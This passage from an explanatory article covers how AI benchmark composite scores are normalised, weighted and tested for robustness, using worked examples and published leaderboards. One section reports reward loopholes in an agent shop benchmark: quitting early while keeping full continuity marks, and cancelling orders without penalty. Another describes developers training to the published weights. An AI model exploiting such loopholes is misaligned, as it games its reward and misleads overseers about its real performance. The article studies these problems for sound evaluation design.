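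A 10-point gap always equals one standard deviation, as Hudson says, but the practical difference can vary a lot. If all the models are nearly equal at some kind of work, a 10-point gap may reflect a difference too small for users to notice. Hudson also points out that scores can shift as the system adds models and benchmarks. An unchanged model will drop below 50 once enough better ones arrive, so the scale is unsuitable for tracking progress over years.

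### Ranks and mean win rate

A builder can also use only the order of the models on each module and ignore the size of the differences between their scores. A model's win rate on a module is the share of the other models it beats, and its mean win rate is the average of these shares over all modules. In the invented example, A gets 0.625, C gets 0.50 and B gets 0.375, so the order is again A, C, B.

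Mean win rate works with any mixture of units. It also suits modules where people can say which of two outputs is better but can't give either a meaningful score. However, it treats A's 22-point lead over B in Coding the same as its 1-point lead in Knowledge, so a small change can have a large effect. If A had answered three fewer Knowledge questions correctly, it would have fallen just below B on that module, and all three models would have tied at 0.50.

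Early versions of HELM, a set of public leaderboards from Stanford University, ranked models by mean win rate. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM's results for 37 models on 16 groups of tests. The top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a weaker model.

This can happen in the invented example if we add a near-copy of C that answers one fewer question correctly than C on each module. C then beats one more model on every module, and its mean win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.67. A beats the copy on Coding and Long tasks but loses to it on Knowledge and Honesty under pressure, so A's mean win rate falls from 0.625 to 0.58 and C takes first place, although C's own scores have not changed.

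Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because developers often release one model in several sizes with similar strengths. They also point out that a developer could exploit the rule by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model. Min-max is much less sensitive to copies, since a near-copy barely extends any module's range.

In *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) introduced a newer HELM leaderboard that ranks models by mean score instead of mean win rate. They dropped mean win rate because it depends on which models are compared and shifts a lot when small score differences reverse ranks. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind HELM, also reports mean scores on its Arabic leaderboard.

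With the mean score, tests on which models' scores are more spread out again have more influence on the ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first among 22 models with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Xu and colleagues attribute its position mainly to a high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. Other models scored highest on the other four tests. Someone who cares little about mathematics would have reason to prefer a different model, but mean win rate would not have reliably identified it.

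### How a weak model can reorder the others

We now add a fourth model, D, to the invented example, with scores of 40, 60, 52 and 30. It beats none of the others on any module, so nobody would choose it. The table shows how adding D affects A, B and C, with a tie counting as half a win.

| Method | A, B, C without D | Order | A, B, C with D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.75, 72.5, 71.75 | A, B, C | 73.75, 72.5, 71.75 | A, B, C |
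| Min-max | 0.58, 0.32, 0.50 | A, C, B | 0.74, 0.56, 0.50 | A, B, C |
| Z-scores | 0.27, −0.35, 0.08 | A, C, B | 0.74, 0.24, 0.08 | A, B, C |
| Mean win rate | 0.625, 0.375, 0.50 | A, C, B | 0.71, 0.58, 0.58 | A, then B and C tied |

Under min-max, adding D changes the scale of only the Knowledge module. Its range grows from 3 points (96 to 99) to 59 points (40 to 99), so C's 3-point lead over B shrinks from 1 to 0.05 after scaling. B leads C by 0.30 on the other three modules combined, so C ranks above B before D is added, and B ranks above C afterwards.

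In Shanghai AI Lab's published results, Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest score, alone or tied, on ten of the eleven general benchmarks. Averaging the min-max scores on all eleven puts Llama-3.3-70B ahead of Llama-3.1-405B by 0.473 to 0.472. When Llama-3.1-8B is left out, Llama-3.1-405B leads by 0.401 to 0.398. The two models are practically tied, so neither order deserves much trust, but the order still depends on whether the comparison includes a far smaller model that nobody would consider as a substitute for either.

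A builder using one of these methods can check for this problem by leaving out each model in turn and recalculating the ranking. The problem matters less when a buyer compares a fixed shortlist once than on a public leaderboard, where each new model can change the order of the old ones.

### Fixed reference ranges

The builder can prevent this by choosing a lower reference point L and an upper one U in advance:

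x = (s − L) / (U − L)

Since b is now the constant U − L, the difference between two models' composites depends only on their own scores, and a third model's scores can't change their order. For raw percentages, L is 0 and U is 100, while the correction for guessing sets L to the chance level. The limits can also come from the marking scale. In WildBench, one of HELM's tests, language models mark conversations from 1 to 10, and Xu and colleagues convert a mark s to (s − 1)/9.

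A fixed range can fit the scores badly. If judges mark a module from 1 to 10 but give nearly every model between 7 and 8, the rescaled scores of those models will differ by at most 0.11. If U, the upper limit of the range, is too low, the best models will all reach 1 and look equal. The builder can revise the range, but the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones.

The choice of range can also decide the ranking. In the invented example, suppose the other modules keep their 0 to 100 scale and the builder picks a higher L for Knowledge, arguing that no serious model scores below it. With L below 50, the order is A, B, C. Between 50 and 80, it becomes A, C, B. Above 80, it becomes C, A, B. The builder therefore needs a reason for L that doesn't depend on these results, such as the chance level or a pass mark, and should publish it before testing the models.

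Artificial Analysis uses a fixed range to bring an Elo rating into its Intelligence Index. AA-Briefcase, the module on long business projects, produces ratings from comparisons of models' work, including comparisons based on how well each submission meets a list of requirements. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that model i beats model j is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are their ratings. Only the difference between ratings affects the prediction, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change nothing. Someone has to fix one point on the scale, and Artificial Analysis does so by setting GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to 1000. It then converts each rating with

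x = (Elo − 500) / 2000

and clips the result so that it stays between 0 and 1.

GPT-5.5 therefore gets 0.25, and a model needs a rating of 2500 for full marks. A lead of 100 Elo points, which in the standard formula means winning 64% of comparisons, adds 0.05 to the module score. At the module's weight of 15%, that adds 0.75 points to a total out of 100. A different divisor would change this gain even if the weight stayed the same.

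Even with a fixed range, a model's rating still depends on other models, because each new model adds comparisons that can shift the estimates. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes a model's rating for the index when it adds the model. This keeps old index scores stable, but two models added months apart may have ratings based on different sets of comparisons. The company may also update the reference parameters as models improve, so that the module's scores still distinguish between them.

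### Scaling to a human or a baseline model

The reference points can also come from people. If r is the chance level and h is the human score,

x = (s − r) / (h − r)

gives 0 to a guesser and 1 to a model that matches the people tested. A reader can interpret this without knowing the test, which makes the method attractive. But the result depends on who those people were, how much time they had and which tools they could use. If only a few people took part, h is uncertain, and the error affects every model's score.

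The method also breaks down when people do little better than chance. If guessing scores 25% and people score 35%, b is only 10 points. Each point on that module then counts seven times as much as a point on a module where guessing also scores 25% but people score 95%, so the hardest test for humans can dominate the composite.

A scale tied to human performance may not stay that way. GDPval-AA, a module of work tasks from 44 occupations, produces an Elo rating. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human expert performance at 1000 on this scale. In September, it tied the scale to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead, setting that model at 1600, and in October it removed the module from the index. The company said the September revision largely preserved the order of the models but shifted their ratings, so a rating of 1000 no longer represented human expert performance.

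Some builders divide each score by that of a baseline model, so that 1.2 means 20% better than the baseline. The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. The table shows the average ratios in the invented example.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.22 | C, B, A |
| B | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.98 | A, B, C |
| C | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.00 | A, B, C |

With A as the baseline, b is 30 for Honesty under pressure and 88 for Coding. An Honesty point then counts almost three times as much as a Coding point, which favours B and C. With C as the baseline, b is 76 for Honesty and 60 for Coding, so a Coding point counts for more. Using a baseline model to fix an Elo scale avoids this problem because it moves every rating by the same amount. This changes a but not b, so the order stays the same unless the shift pushes a rating past one of the clipping limits.

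## Setting the weights and testing how far they decide the ranking

A module's influence on the ranking depends on its weight, its scale and how far apart the models score on it. Giving four modules 25% each sets only the weights. A module's nominal weight is the share the formula assigns to it. Its effective weight is the share of the differences between models' composite scores that it produces, which can be close to zero or close to 100% whatever its nominal weight.

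### Nominal and effective weight

Because C is the sum of the terms wᵢsᵢ, its variance splits into one part for each module:

Var(C) = w₁Cov(s₁, C) + w₂Cov(s₂, C) + … + wₖCov(sₖ, C)

Dividing each part by the total gives the effective weights, which add up to 1:

eᵢ = wᵢ Cov(sᵢ, C) / Var(C)

The covariance Cov(sᵢ, C) is large when models' scores on module i vary widely and rise and fall with the composite.

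Suppose two uncorrelated modules each have a nominal weight of one half. Models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points on the first and 20 points on the second. The first module contributes 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the variance of the composite score, and the second contributes 0.5² × 20² = 100. Their effective weights are therefore 1/101 (about 1%) and 100/101 (about 99%), so the ranking depends almost entirely on the second module.

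A milder version of this occurs in *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), a real benchmark in which AI agents run a simulated online clothes shop. Business results make up 70% of the score, reliability (shipping on time and handling returns) 20%, and continuity (the share of working periods that the agent attended) 10%. All seven models in the main comparison got full marks for continuity, so its effective weight was 0%. The published averages give effective weights of 87% for business results and 13% for reliability.

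Effective weights depend on which models are compared as well as on the formula. In a separate training experiment, Raghuvanshi and colleagues ran a smaller model that averaged only 0.52 on continuity. Adding a model like that to the comparison would give continuity some influence again.

The calculation gives a stranger result for the invented example.

| Module (invented) | Nominal weight | Effective weight | Contribution to A's lead over B |
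|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 25% | −20% | +0.25 |
| Coding | 25% | 359% | +5.5 |
| Long tasks | 25% | 359% | +5.5 |
| Honesty under pressure | 25% | −598% | −10 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | +1.25 |

A negative effective weight means that models with higher scores on the module tend to have lower composites. The figures are so large because the modules nearly cancel out. Scores on Honesty under pressure range over 46 points, but the composites range over only 2. Effective weights are hard to read as shares here. The last column, which splits the gap between two particular models, is easier to interpret.

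A builder can choose the effective weights first and work backwards to the nominal ones. In the two-module case, nominal weights of 91% and 9% make the two contributions equal, as does z-scoring both modules and weighting them equally. But if the models hardly differ on the first module, either method mostly amplifies noise. Effective weights are more useful as a check. If a builder claims that honesty makes up a quarter of the score but finds that it produces 1% of the differences, they have to change either the formula or the claim.

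### Equal weights

Equal weights are the default, and their defenders often cite Howard Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) and Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Both papers deal with predicting an outcome, such as a student's later grades, from several measurements. Regression finds the weights that best fit past cases, but it also fits chance patterns in the sample. Equal weights on standardised measurements often predict new cases almost as well, and sometimes better. Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing what to measure and at judging whether a higher value is better or worse, but bad at combining the measurements in their heads.

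The algebra for two standardised modules shows why the exact weights often matter little. If the modules correlate at r, an average with weights of 50% and 50% correlates with one that uses 75% and 25% at

√(4(1 + r) / (5 + 3r))

With r = 0.79, the average correlation between capability benchmarks in the leaderboard study described earlier, tripling one of two equal weights hardly changes the score. The old and new scores correlate at 0.99. That correlation falls to 0.89 when the modules are unrelated, and to 0.68 when r = −0.64, as for MATH and MuSR among 188 well-known models. Even at 0.99, the leader can change when the best models are nearly tied.

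Equal weights work less well when modules conflict, when one module is far more relevant than the rest, or when one is much noisier. In those cases, regression can find clearly better weights if there is enough data. The argument for equal weights also depends on having an outcome to predict. Most AI composites have no such outcome, so nobody can test how well equal weights perform for them. Even so, precise weights matter little when modules agree. Both papers concern standardised measurements, so they don't support a plain average of raw percentages with very different spreads.

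### Weights by category and by number of questions

If every test has equal weight, subjects with more tests count more toward the total. Weighting by category avoids this. The Intelligence Index gives each of its four categories 25%, so adding another coding test would split coding's 25% among more tests without increasing it.

The builder then has to decide what counts as a category, and that choice can determine the ranking. In the invented example, if Coding and Long tasks share a category while Knowledge and Honesty under pressure each have their own, the composites become 70.3 for A, 76 for B and 77 for C. With only two categories, capability and disposition, they are 59.2 for A, 71.7 for B and 73.2 for C. Both groupings sound reasonable, but either one moves A from first place to last.

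Some composites pool all questions and report the share that a model passed, which weights each module by its number of questions. If questions are equally noisy, this gives the smallest sampling error of any set of weights. But the number of questions mostly reflects how easy they were to write and grade. Pooling the tasks of the Intelligence Index would give 58% of the weight to AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 short factual questions, and 0.8% to CritPt, which has 40 research-level physics problems.

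### Expert judgement

A builder can also ask experts in the field to set the weights. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes several ways to do this. In the simplest, each expert distributes a fixed number of points over the indicators, and the builder averages the results. The *Handbook* treats weights as value judgements whatever method produces them.

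The weights in a weighted average determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. StoreBench weights business results at 70% and reliability at 20%, so a gain of 0.07 in reliability makes up for a loss of 0.02 in business results. It is therefore better to ask experts how much business performance they would give up for a given gain in reliability than to ask how important reliability is. Their answer depends on how the scores are scaled, so the builder has to settle the normalisation first.

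Raghuvanshi and colleagues state that their weights encode a judgement about what matters in running a shop. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents behave like human participants in ten online psychology experiments, gives reasons for its weights. Completing the experiment counts for 15% because it is only a prerequisite, and accuracy counts for 35% because it is the conventional measure of performance. The remaining 50% depends on whether the agent's data show the patterns that people reliably produce, which is what the benchmark adds to earlier ones. Readers can dispute these reasons because they are stated, though they don't prove that 50% is better than 40%.

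Rules for missing modules also change the weights. Two CogArena experiments have no accuracy score, so Fernandez and colleagues divide its 35% between the other two modules in proportion to their weights, which raises completion's weight to 23%. An agent that presses random keys always reaches the end, and it scores 37.8 out of 100 on those two experiments, compared with an average of 29.7 on the other eight.

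### Frequency of use at work

For its frequency-weighted capability indexes, Artificial Analysis draws on a classification of work activities in the style of O*NET, a US government database of occupations. Weighting by frequency suits buyers because the composite then approximates average performance over the work they have in mind. Outsiders can also check the weights by counting tasks, and they can dispute the counts.

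Frequency doesn't measure how much harm a failure does. The healthcare index gives 10% to non-hallucination, which it describes as avoiding invented drug interactions, doses and guidelines, and 15% to agentic tool use, such as completing patient support workflows. A wrong dose can do far more harm than a failed workflow, so a hospital might want weights based on frequency multiplied by harm. The finance index gives non-hallucination 15%, while the engineering and economics indexes have no separate weight for it. All the published weights are multiples of 5%, so they are approximate at best.

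### Weights computed from the scores

Data-driven methods calculate weights from the scores themselves, which makes them look objective. Principal component analysis finds the combination of modules with the largest variance, for a fixed sum of squared weights. It favours modules that agree with one another and, if the scores aren't standardised, modules with a wide spread. CRITIC, a method from decision analysis, favours modules that disagree with the rest. In its standard form, the weight of module j is proportional to

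σⱼ × Σₖ(1 − rⱼₖ)

where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the module's normalised scores, rⱼₖ is its correlation with module k, and the sum runs over the other modules.

Suppose a composite contains two coding tests that correlate at 0.9 and a third module that correlates with neither, all with the same spread.

| Method | Coding test 1 | Coding test 2 | Third module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% |
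| First principal component | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| CRITIC | 26% | 26% | 48% |

From the same data, one method ignores the third module and the other gives it nearly half the total weight. Neither uses information about what the module tests, so the same scores would produce the same weights whether it tested honesty or generated random numbers. The weights measure spread and overlap, which don't necessarily reflect importance. The *Handbook* makes this point about weights from principal components, which correct for overlapping information but don't measure an indicator's theoretical importance.

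Principal components can produce weights with opposite signs. In the invented example, the first component gives Coding and Honesty under pressure opposite signs because they correlate at almost −1. Applying CRITIC to min-max scores raises the weight on Honesty under pressure to 32%, which moves C ahead of A.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, used CRITIC to rank benchmarks instead of models. They scored 158 benchmarks on how well each separates models, how much room for improvement it leaves, and how widely it is reported for capable models. CRITIC gave these properties weights of 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%, respectively. The result is close to a plain average, but the small differences in weight still affect the order of benchmarks with similar scores. With equal weights, LiveCodeBench would move from behind SimpleQA and ARC-AGI-2 to ahead of both.

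Zhu and colleagues present automated weighting as a way to eliminate subjective bias. They also found that CRITIC's rankings changed less than equally weighted ones when they added noise or removed models. That stability is an advantage, but a stable ranking can still rest on the wrong weights. The index also still depends on its builders' judgement, since they chose its three properties and set an 80/20 split within the second by hand.

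### Training for the weights

Once a builder publishes the weights, developers can train for them. Gaining one point on a module raises the composite by w/b, so a developer who wants a higher total will look for modules where w/b is large and points are easy to gain. With equal weights on raw percentages, model A needs four more points on any module to raise its composite by one. It has only 3 points left to gain on Knowledge but 70 on Honesty under pressure, so its developer has an incentive to work on a module where the model is weak. However, the easiest way to raise that score may be to train on the test's style of question, without making the model more honest elsewhere.

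Weights affect a model most directly when the composite also serves as its training reward. StoreBench is both a benchmark and a training environment. Raghuvanshi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on five short shop scenarios, mostly with a modified version of the composite as the reward. The model's average composite score on eleven other scenarios rose from 0.136 to 0.373. Reliability and continuity account for 0.076 of that gain, and the heavily weighted business part accounts for the rest, about two thirds. The trained model still passed only 3 of 99 episodes.

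The same project shows why each part needs protection even if its weight is small. An early version calculated continuity from the working periods the agent played, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods still got full marks. An agent could also cancel all open orders at the end without penalty. Raghuvanshi and colleagues closed these loopholes, and they now rerun a script that tries every known exploit whenever they recalibrate the benchmark.

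A builder can weaken the incentive to train for the weights by keeping the questions private, spreading a category's weight over several tests, or replacing tests often. Keeping the weights secret would also make this training harder, but readers could no longer judge the score.

### Break-even weights

Nobody can prove that a weight of 25% is right, but a builder can calculate how far it would have to move before the ranking changed. Suppose Honesty under pressure has weight h and the other three modules share the rest equally. The composites are then

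A: 88.33(1 − h) + 30h

B: 73.33(1 − h) + 70h

C: 70.33(1 − h) + 76h

A leads B by 15 points on the average of the other modules and trails B by 40 on Honesty under pressure. If h is the weight on Honesty under pressure, A and B tie when 15(1 − h) = 40h, so h = 15/55, or 27.3%. B leads C by 3 points on the average of the other modules and trails C by 6 on Honesty under pressure, so they tie when 3(1 − h) = 6h, or h = 1/3. A ranks first when h is below 27.3%, B when it is between 27.3% and 33.3%, and C when it is higher.

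The same calculation works for the other modules, always with the remaining weight divided equally.

| Module (invented) | Current weight | First place changes when the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 25% | rises above 62.5%, to C |
| Coding | 25% | falls below 20.5%, to B |
| Long tasks | 25% | falls below 20.5%, to B |
| Honesty under pressure | 25% | rises above 27.3%, to B |

People can disagree about the weight of Knowledge without affecting which model comes first. But raising the weight of Honesty under pressure by only 2.3 percentage points changes the leader, and hardly anyone could defend 25% while rejecting 28%. Publishing a table like this lets readers with other priorities check whether their weights would change the result.

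### How much of a lead could be chance

The questions in a module are a sample of those the builder could have asked, and another sample would give slightly different scores. For a module with n questions and a pass rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), if the questions are independent. The composite's standard error is then

SE(C) = √(Σwᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ)

This gives standard errors of 1.26 points for A and 1.50 for B. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.26² + 1.50²), or about 1.95. A leads by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from −2.6 to +5.1, so the data are compatible with B being the better model. To distinguish a true gap of 1.25 points from zero at the 95% level, the builder would need nearly 1,900 questions per module instead of 200.

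In practice, both models answer the same questions and tend to fail the same hard ones. This makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2Cov(A, B)

If the two models' results correlate at 0.3 across the questions of each module, the standard error falls to 1.64. It falls to 1.36 with the greatest possible overlap, where the weaker model on each module passes only questions that the stronger one also passes. Even then, the lead is smaller than its standard error. A builder should calculate the standard error from the question-by-question differences, which automatically accounts for the overlap.

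A high weight on a short module adds a lot of noise. In the Intelligence Index, CritPt and HLE-Diamond each count for 10%. At a pass rate of 50%, sampling error from CritPt's 40 problems would add a standard error of 0.79 points to the index, while sampling error from HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions would add 0.16. Running the same problems several times reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but not the error from having only 40 problems.

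Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that one model is better than the one ranked just below it. When they resampled the questions, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. Neighbours on a list of thousands are bound to be close, so a difference of one rank usually carries no information, though the leaderboard may still separate good models from bad ones.

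Yang and Chen worry mainly that developers may test several variants of a model privately and submit only the best. If A's developer had tried five equally good variants with independent errors, picking the highest score would have added about 1.5 points on average through luck alone, which is more than A's lead.

The effect is smaller if the variants' errors are positively correlated, and the estimated correlation depends on what the analyst resamples. Within one family of models, Yang and Chen found that composite scores had a correlation of 0.46 when they resampled individual questions, and 0.92 when they resampled the subjects of MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge. With A's standard error unchanged, these correlations would reduce the 1.5 points to 1.1 and 0.4. An analyst should resample questions to learn whether the result would hold for other questions on the same subjects, and resample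 subjects to learn whether it would hold for other subjects.

### Rank intervals

A rank interval shows the range of places a model could plausibly take given sampling error. The builder redraws the questions many times, ranks the models each time and reports the central part of each model's ranks. In the invented example, with independent errors, A comes first in about 66% of draws, second in 26% and third in 8%. Its interval runs from first to second place if the builder keeps the central 80% of draws, and from first to third with the central 90%.

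*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) uses such intervals to sort models into tiers within which the data can't determine the order. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the leading tier contains 13 models with 80% intervals, 15 with 90%, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. On the telecom part of Tau2, a test of customer-service agents, the leading tier grows only from one model to three. The interval level is another choice the builder should fix in advance, because someone who wants a sole winner can often shrink the leading tier by lowering the level.

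Such intervals may matter more at the top of a ranking than at the bottom. In the re-ranking by Hardy and colleagues described earlier, only one model in the top 1% stayed in place, compared with 64% of the bottom 1%.

Ordinary rank intervals hold the weights fixed, so they show how the ranking could change with a different set of questions, but not with different weights.

### Random weights and dropped modules

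To test the weights, a builder can draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each model comes first. If every combination of four weights is equally likely in the invented example, A leads in 58% of cases, C in 34% and B in 8%. B comes second under equal weights but leads least often, because it comes first only in a narrow band between weights that favour A and weights that favour C. These percentages are the share of weightings under which each model leads, not the probability that it is the best. They include weightings that nobody would defend, such as 90% for Knowledge, so a builder should also test a range that informed people might propose.

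Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard. A parameter called α controls how closely the weights cluster around the equal share of 16.7%. The middle column below is calculated from the formula for the distribution of these weights.

| α | Standard deviation of each weight, in percentage points | Leader changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 12% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 19% |
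| 1 (all combinations equally likely) | 14.1 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29.5 | 63% |

23 models reached first place when α was 1. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH. That is in the top tenth, but someone who wanted a model for mathematics would have had hundreds of better choices.

Dropping a module, which sets its weight to zero, is a harsher test. In the invented example, A stays first without Knowledge or without Honesty under pressure, and falls to last without Coding, as it did without Long tasks. Sha and Zhao tried every set of four tests from the leaderboard's six. They compared the resulting rankings with the full one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The best set reached 0.943 and the worst 0.764. They conclude that the choice of tests affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. Removing one of the three properties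 in *Benchmark Health Index* also changed its ranking, moving benchmarks by 11 to 16 places on average and one of them by 82.

An earlier paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024), gives a reason to expect this instability. Zhang and Hardt treated tests as voters and models as candidates. They found that the more differently a benchmark's tests ranked the models, the more the overall ranking shifted in response to changes that should have been irrelevant. A builder who adds tests to broaden a benchmark should therefore expect a less stable winner, though this doesn't show that the added tests are bad.

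The leading models in CogArena and StoreBench stayed in the lead when the benchmarks' builders tested the rankings. Fernandez and colleagues recalculated CogArena's composite scores under three alternative weightings, including one that ignored completion and accuracy. With all sessions included, the four models kept the same order under every weighting. The choice of sessions mattered more than the weights. Many sessions ended too early to test the behavioural patterns properly, and excluding them raised Qwen3-VL-235B from 26.4 to 48.3 and changed the order of second to fourth place. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first with or without those sessions.

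Raghuvanshi and colleagues compared three weightings of StoreBench: the published one, one with twice as much weight on reliability, and one with business results alone. The top four and the last place never changed, and the published averages guaranteed this in advance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-Max come in that order on both business and reliability, and no other model beats any of them on either part, so no set of positive weights can reorder them. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol can change places, when the weight of reliability exceeds about 53% of the weight of business. Anyone building a composite score should check for this kind of dominance first, because it settles some comparisons without simulation.

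The test covered only the models, but StoreBench also reports that human experts outscored all of them, with 0.708 against 0.700 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The experts were better on reliability (0.944 against 0.852) and slightly worse on business (0.599 against 0.614), so their lead does depend on the weights. With continuity fixed at 10%, the lead disappears once reliability counts for less than 12.6%. It depends even more on which human attempts are counted. Three of the 33 results came from repeat attempts, two of them after coaching. Counting the earliest completed attempts instead lowers the human average to 0.656, below both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8.

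For this reason, the *Handbook* recommends varying several choices at once. In each run, a builder can randomly draw the normalisation, the weights, the set of modules and the treatment of missing data, and record the resulting ranking. The builder can then work out which choice accounts for most of the change in the rankings.

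## Choosing the rule that combines the modules

In the invented example, Model A has the highest plain average even though it fails 70% of the honesty questions. It trails Model B by 40 points on Honesty under pressure, but its leads over B on Knowledge, Coding and Long tasks more than make up for that. A rule that lets high scores on some modules offset a low score on another is called compensatory.

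In a weighted average, one point on module i makes up for wᵢ/wⱼ points on module j, whether a model scores 5 or 95. With equal weights, A could fall to 25 on Honesty before B caught up. A higher weight on Honesty makes a failure there lower the composite more, but a model can still make up for it with coding skill. A builder who wants each lost point to count more as the score gets lower, or wants nothing to make up for a failure, needs a different rule.

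### From the average to the minimum

The power mean is a family of rules that runs from full compensation to none. With weights that add up to 1 and an exponent p, it is

Mₚ = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + … + wₖsₖᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the weighted average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₖ^wₖ. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest module score.

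| Rule (equal weights) | p | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 73.75 | 72.5 | 71.75 | A, B, C |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 69.6 | B, C, A |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 59.3 | 70.1 | 67.6 | B, C, A |
| Minimum | −∞ | 30 | 58 | 52 | B, C, A |

A ranks first only while p is above about 0.7, and it is last once p drops below about 0.5.

Power means have rates of exchange too, but these depend on the scores. For small changes, one point on module i makes up for (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1−p) points on module j. For model A, with 97 on Knowledge and 30 on Honesty, one Honesty point is worth one Knowledge point in the arithmetic mean, 3.2 in the geometric mean and 10.5 in the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, no gain in Knowledge can make up for the loss of an Honesty point.

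The choice of p can follow from how people will use the model. Suppose each module score is the chance that a model succeeds at a task of that kind. If a user's next task is equally likely to be of any kind, the chance of success is the arithmetic mean. If a job needs one success of each kind and the successes are independent, the chance is the product of the four scores, which is 20% for A, 26% for B and 23% for C. The geometric mean always ranks models in the same order as this product. If the user repeats each task until the model succeeds, the average number of attempts per task is 1.69 for A, 1.43 for B and 1.48 for C, which gives the same ranking as the harmonic mean. The minimum suits a user, or an attacker, who always sends the kind of task that the model handles worst.

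### What a zero does

When the power mean's exponent p is 0 or less, a single module score of zero makes the composite zero. A model with 100 on nine modules and 0 on a tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of 0. If the tenth score rises to 1, the arithmetic mean goes up by 0.1 and the geometric mean rises to 63. With p between 0 and 1, a zero lowers the composite but doesn't make it zero.

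The builder therefore has to know what a zero means on each module. In a weighted average, the ranking depends on the unit of each scale and not on its zero point. The reverse is true of a geometric mean. Doubling every score on one module multiplies every model's composite by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. For the same reason, dividing by a baseline model's scores, which reversed the ranking with averages, can't change it here. But moving the zero point can change the ranking or make it impossible to rank the models. After min-max scaling, A, B and C each have a 0 on at least one module, so all three geometric means are 0. After z-scoring, some scores are negative, so the geometric mean has no sensible value.

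An arithmetic mean gives the same order whether it is taken over pass rates or failure rates, but a geometric mean can give different orders. A fails 3, 12, 20 and 70% of the questions on the four modules. The geometric mean of the failure rates is 15.0 for A, 20.3 for B and 14.7 for C, so C is best and B is worst, whereas the geometric mean of the pass rates put B first. The order changes because a geometric mean depends on ratios. A rise in pass rate from 30 to 60% counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2%, and C's failure rate of 1% on Knowledge is a fourfold advantage over B's 4%, although their pass rates are 99 and 96%.

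### The Human Development Index

Economists argued about how to combine components into one score before AI researchers did. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes, combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one score for each country. It was an arithmetic mean until 2010, when UNDP switched to a geometric mean so that a high value on one component could no longer fully make up for a low value on another.

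Zimbabwe's score that year depended heavily on where the income scale started. UNDP had set the bottom of the scale at $163 a year, and Zimbabwe's income per person was $176. On a logarithmic scale, that gave an income component of about 0.01 and an overall index of 0.14, the lowest of any country. With the bottom at $100, the value UNDP later adopted, the same data would have given an index of about 0.26. Under the arithmetic mean, the index would have risen only from 0.32 to 0.34.

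The economist Martin Ravallion criticised the new formula in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010). He calculated that in Zimbabwe, about 50 cents of extra annual income per person would raise the index by as much as one more year of life expectancy. In the richest countries, it would take almost $9,000. A poor country's index could therefore rise with a little economic growth even if its health system collapsed. Ravallion accepted that the components shouldn't be perfect substitutes, but argued that a different formula could achieve this without such tradeoffs.

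His criticism applies to any AI composite that uses a geometric mean. Readers can't work out the rates of exchange between modules from equal published weights, so a builder should calculate those rates for a few real models and check whether anyone would defend them.

### The dispute over an AGI score

The same disagreement arose in October 2025 over how to score progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult: an AI counts as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that person's. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence, and gives each a weight of 10%. The AGI score is the sum of the ten weighted scores.

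| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
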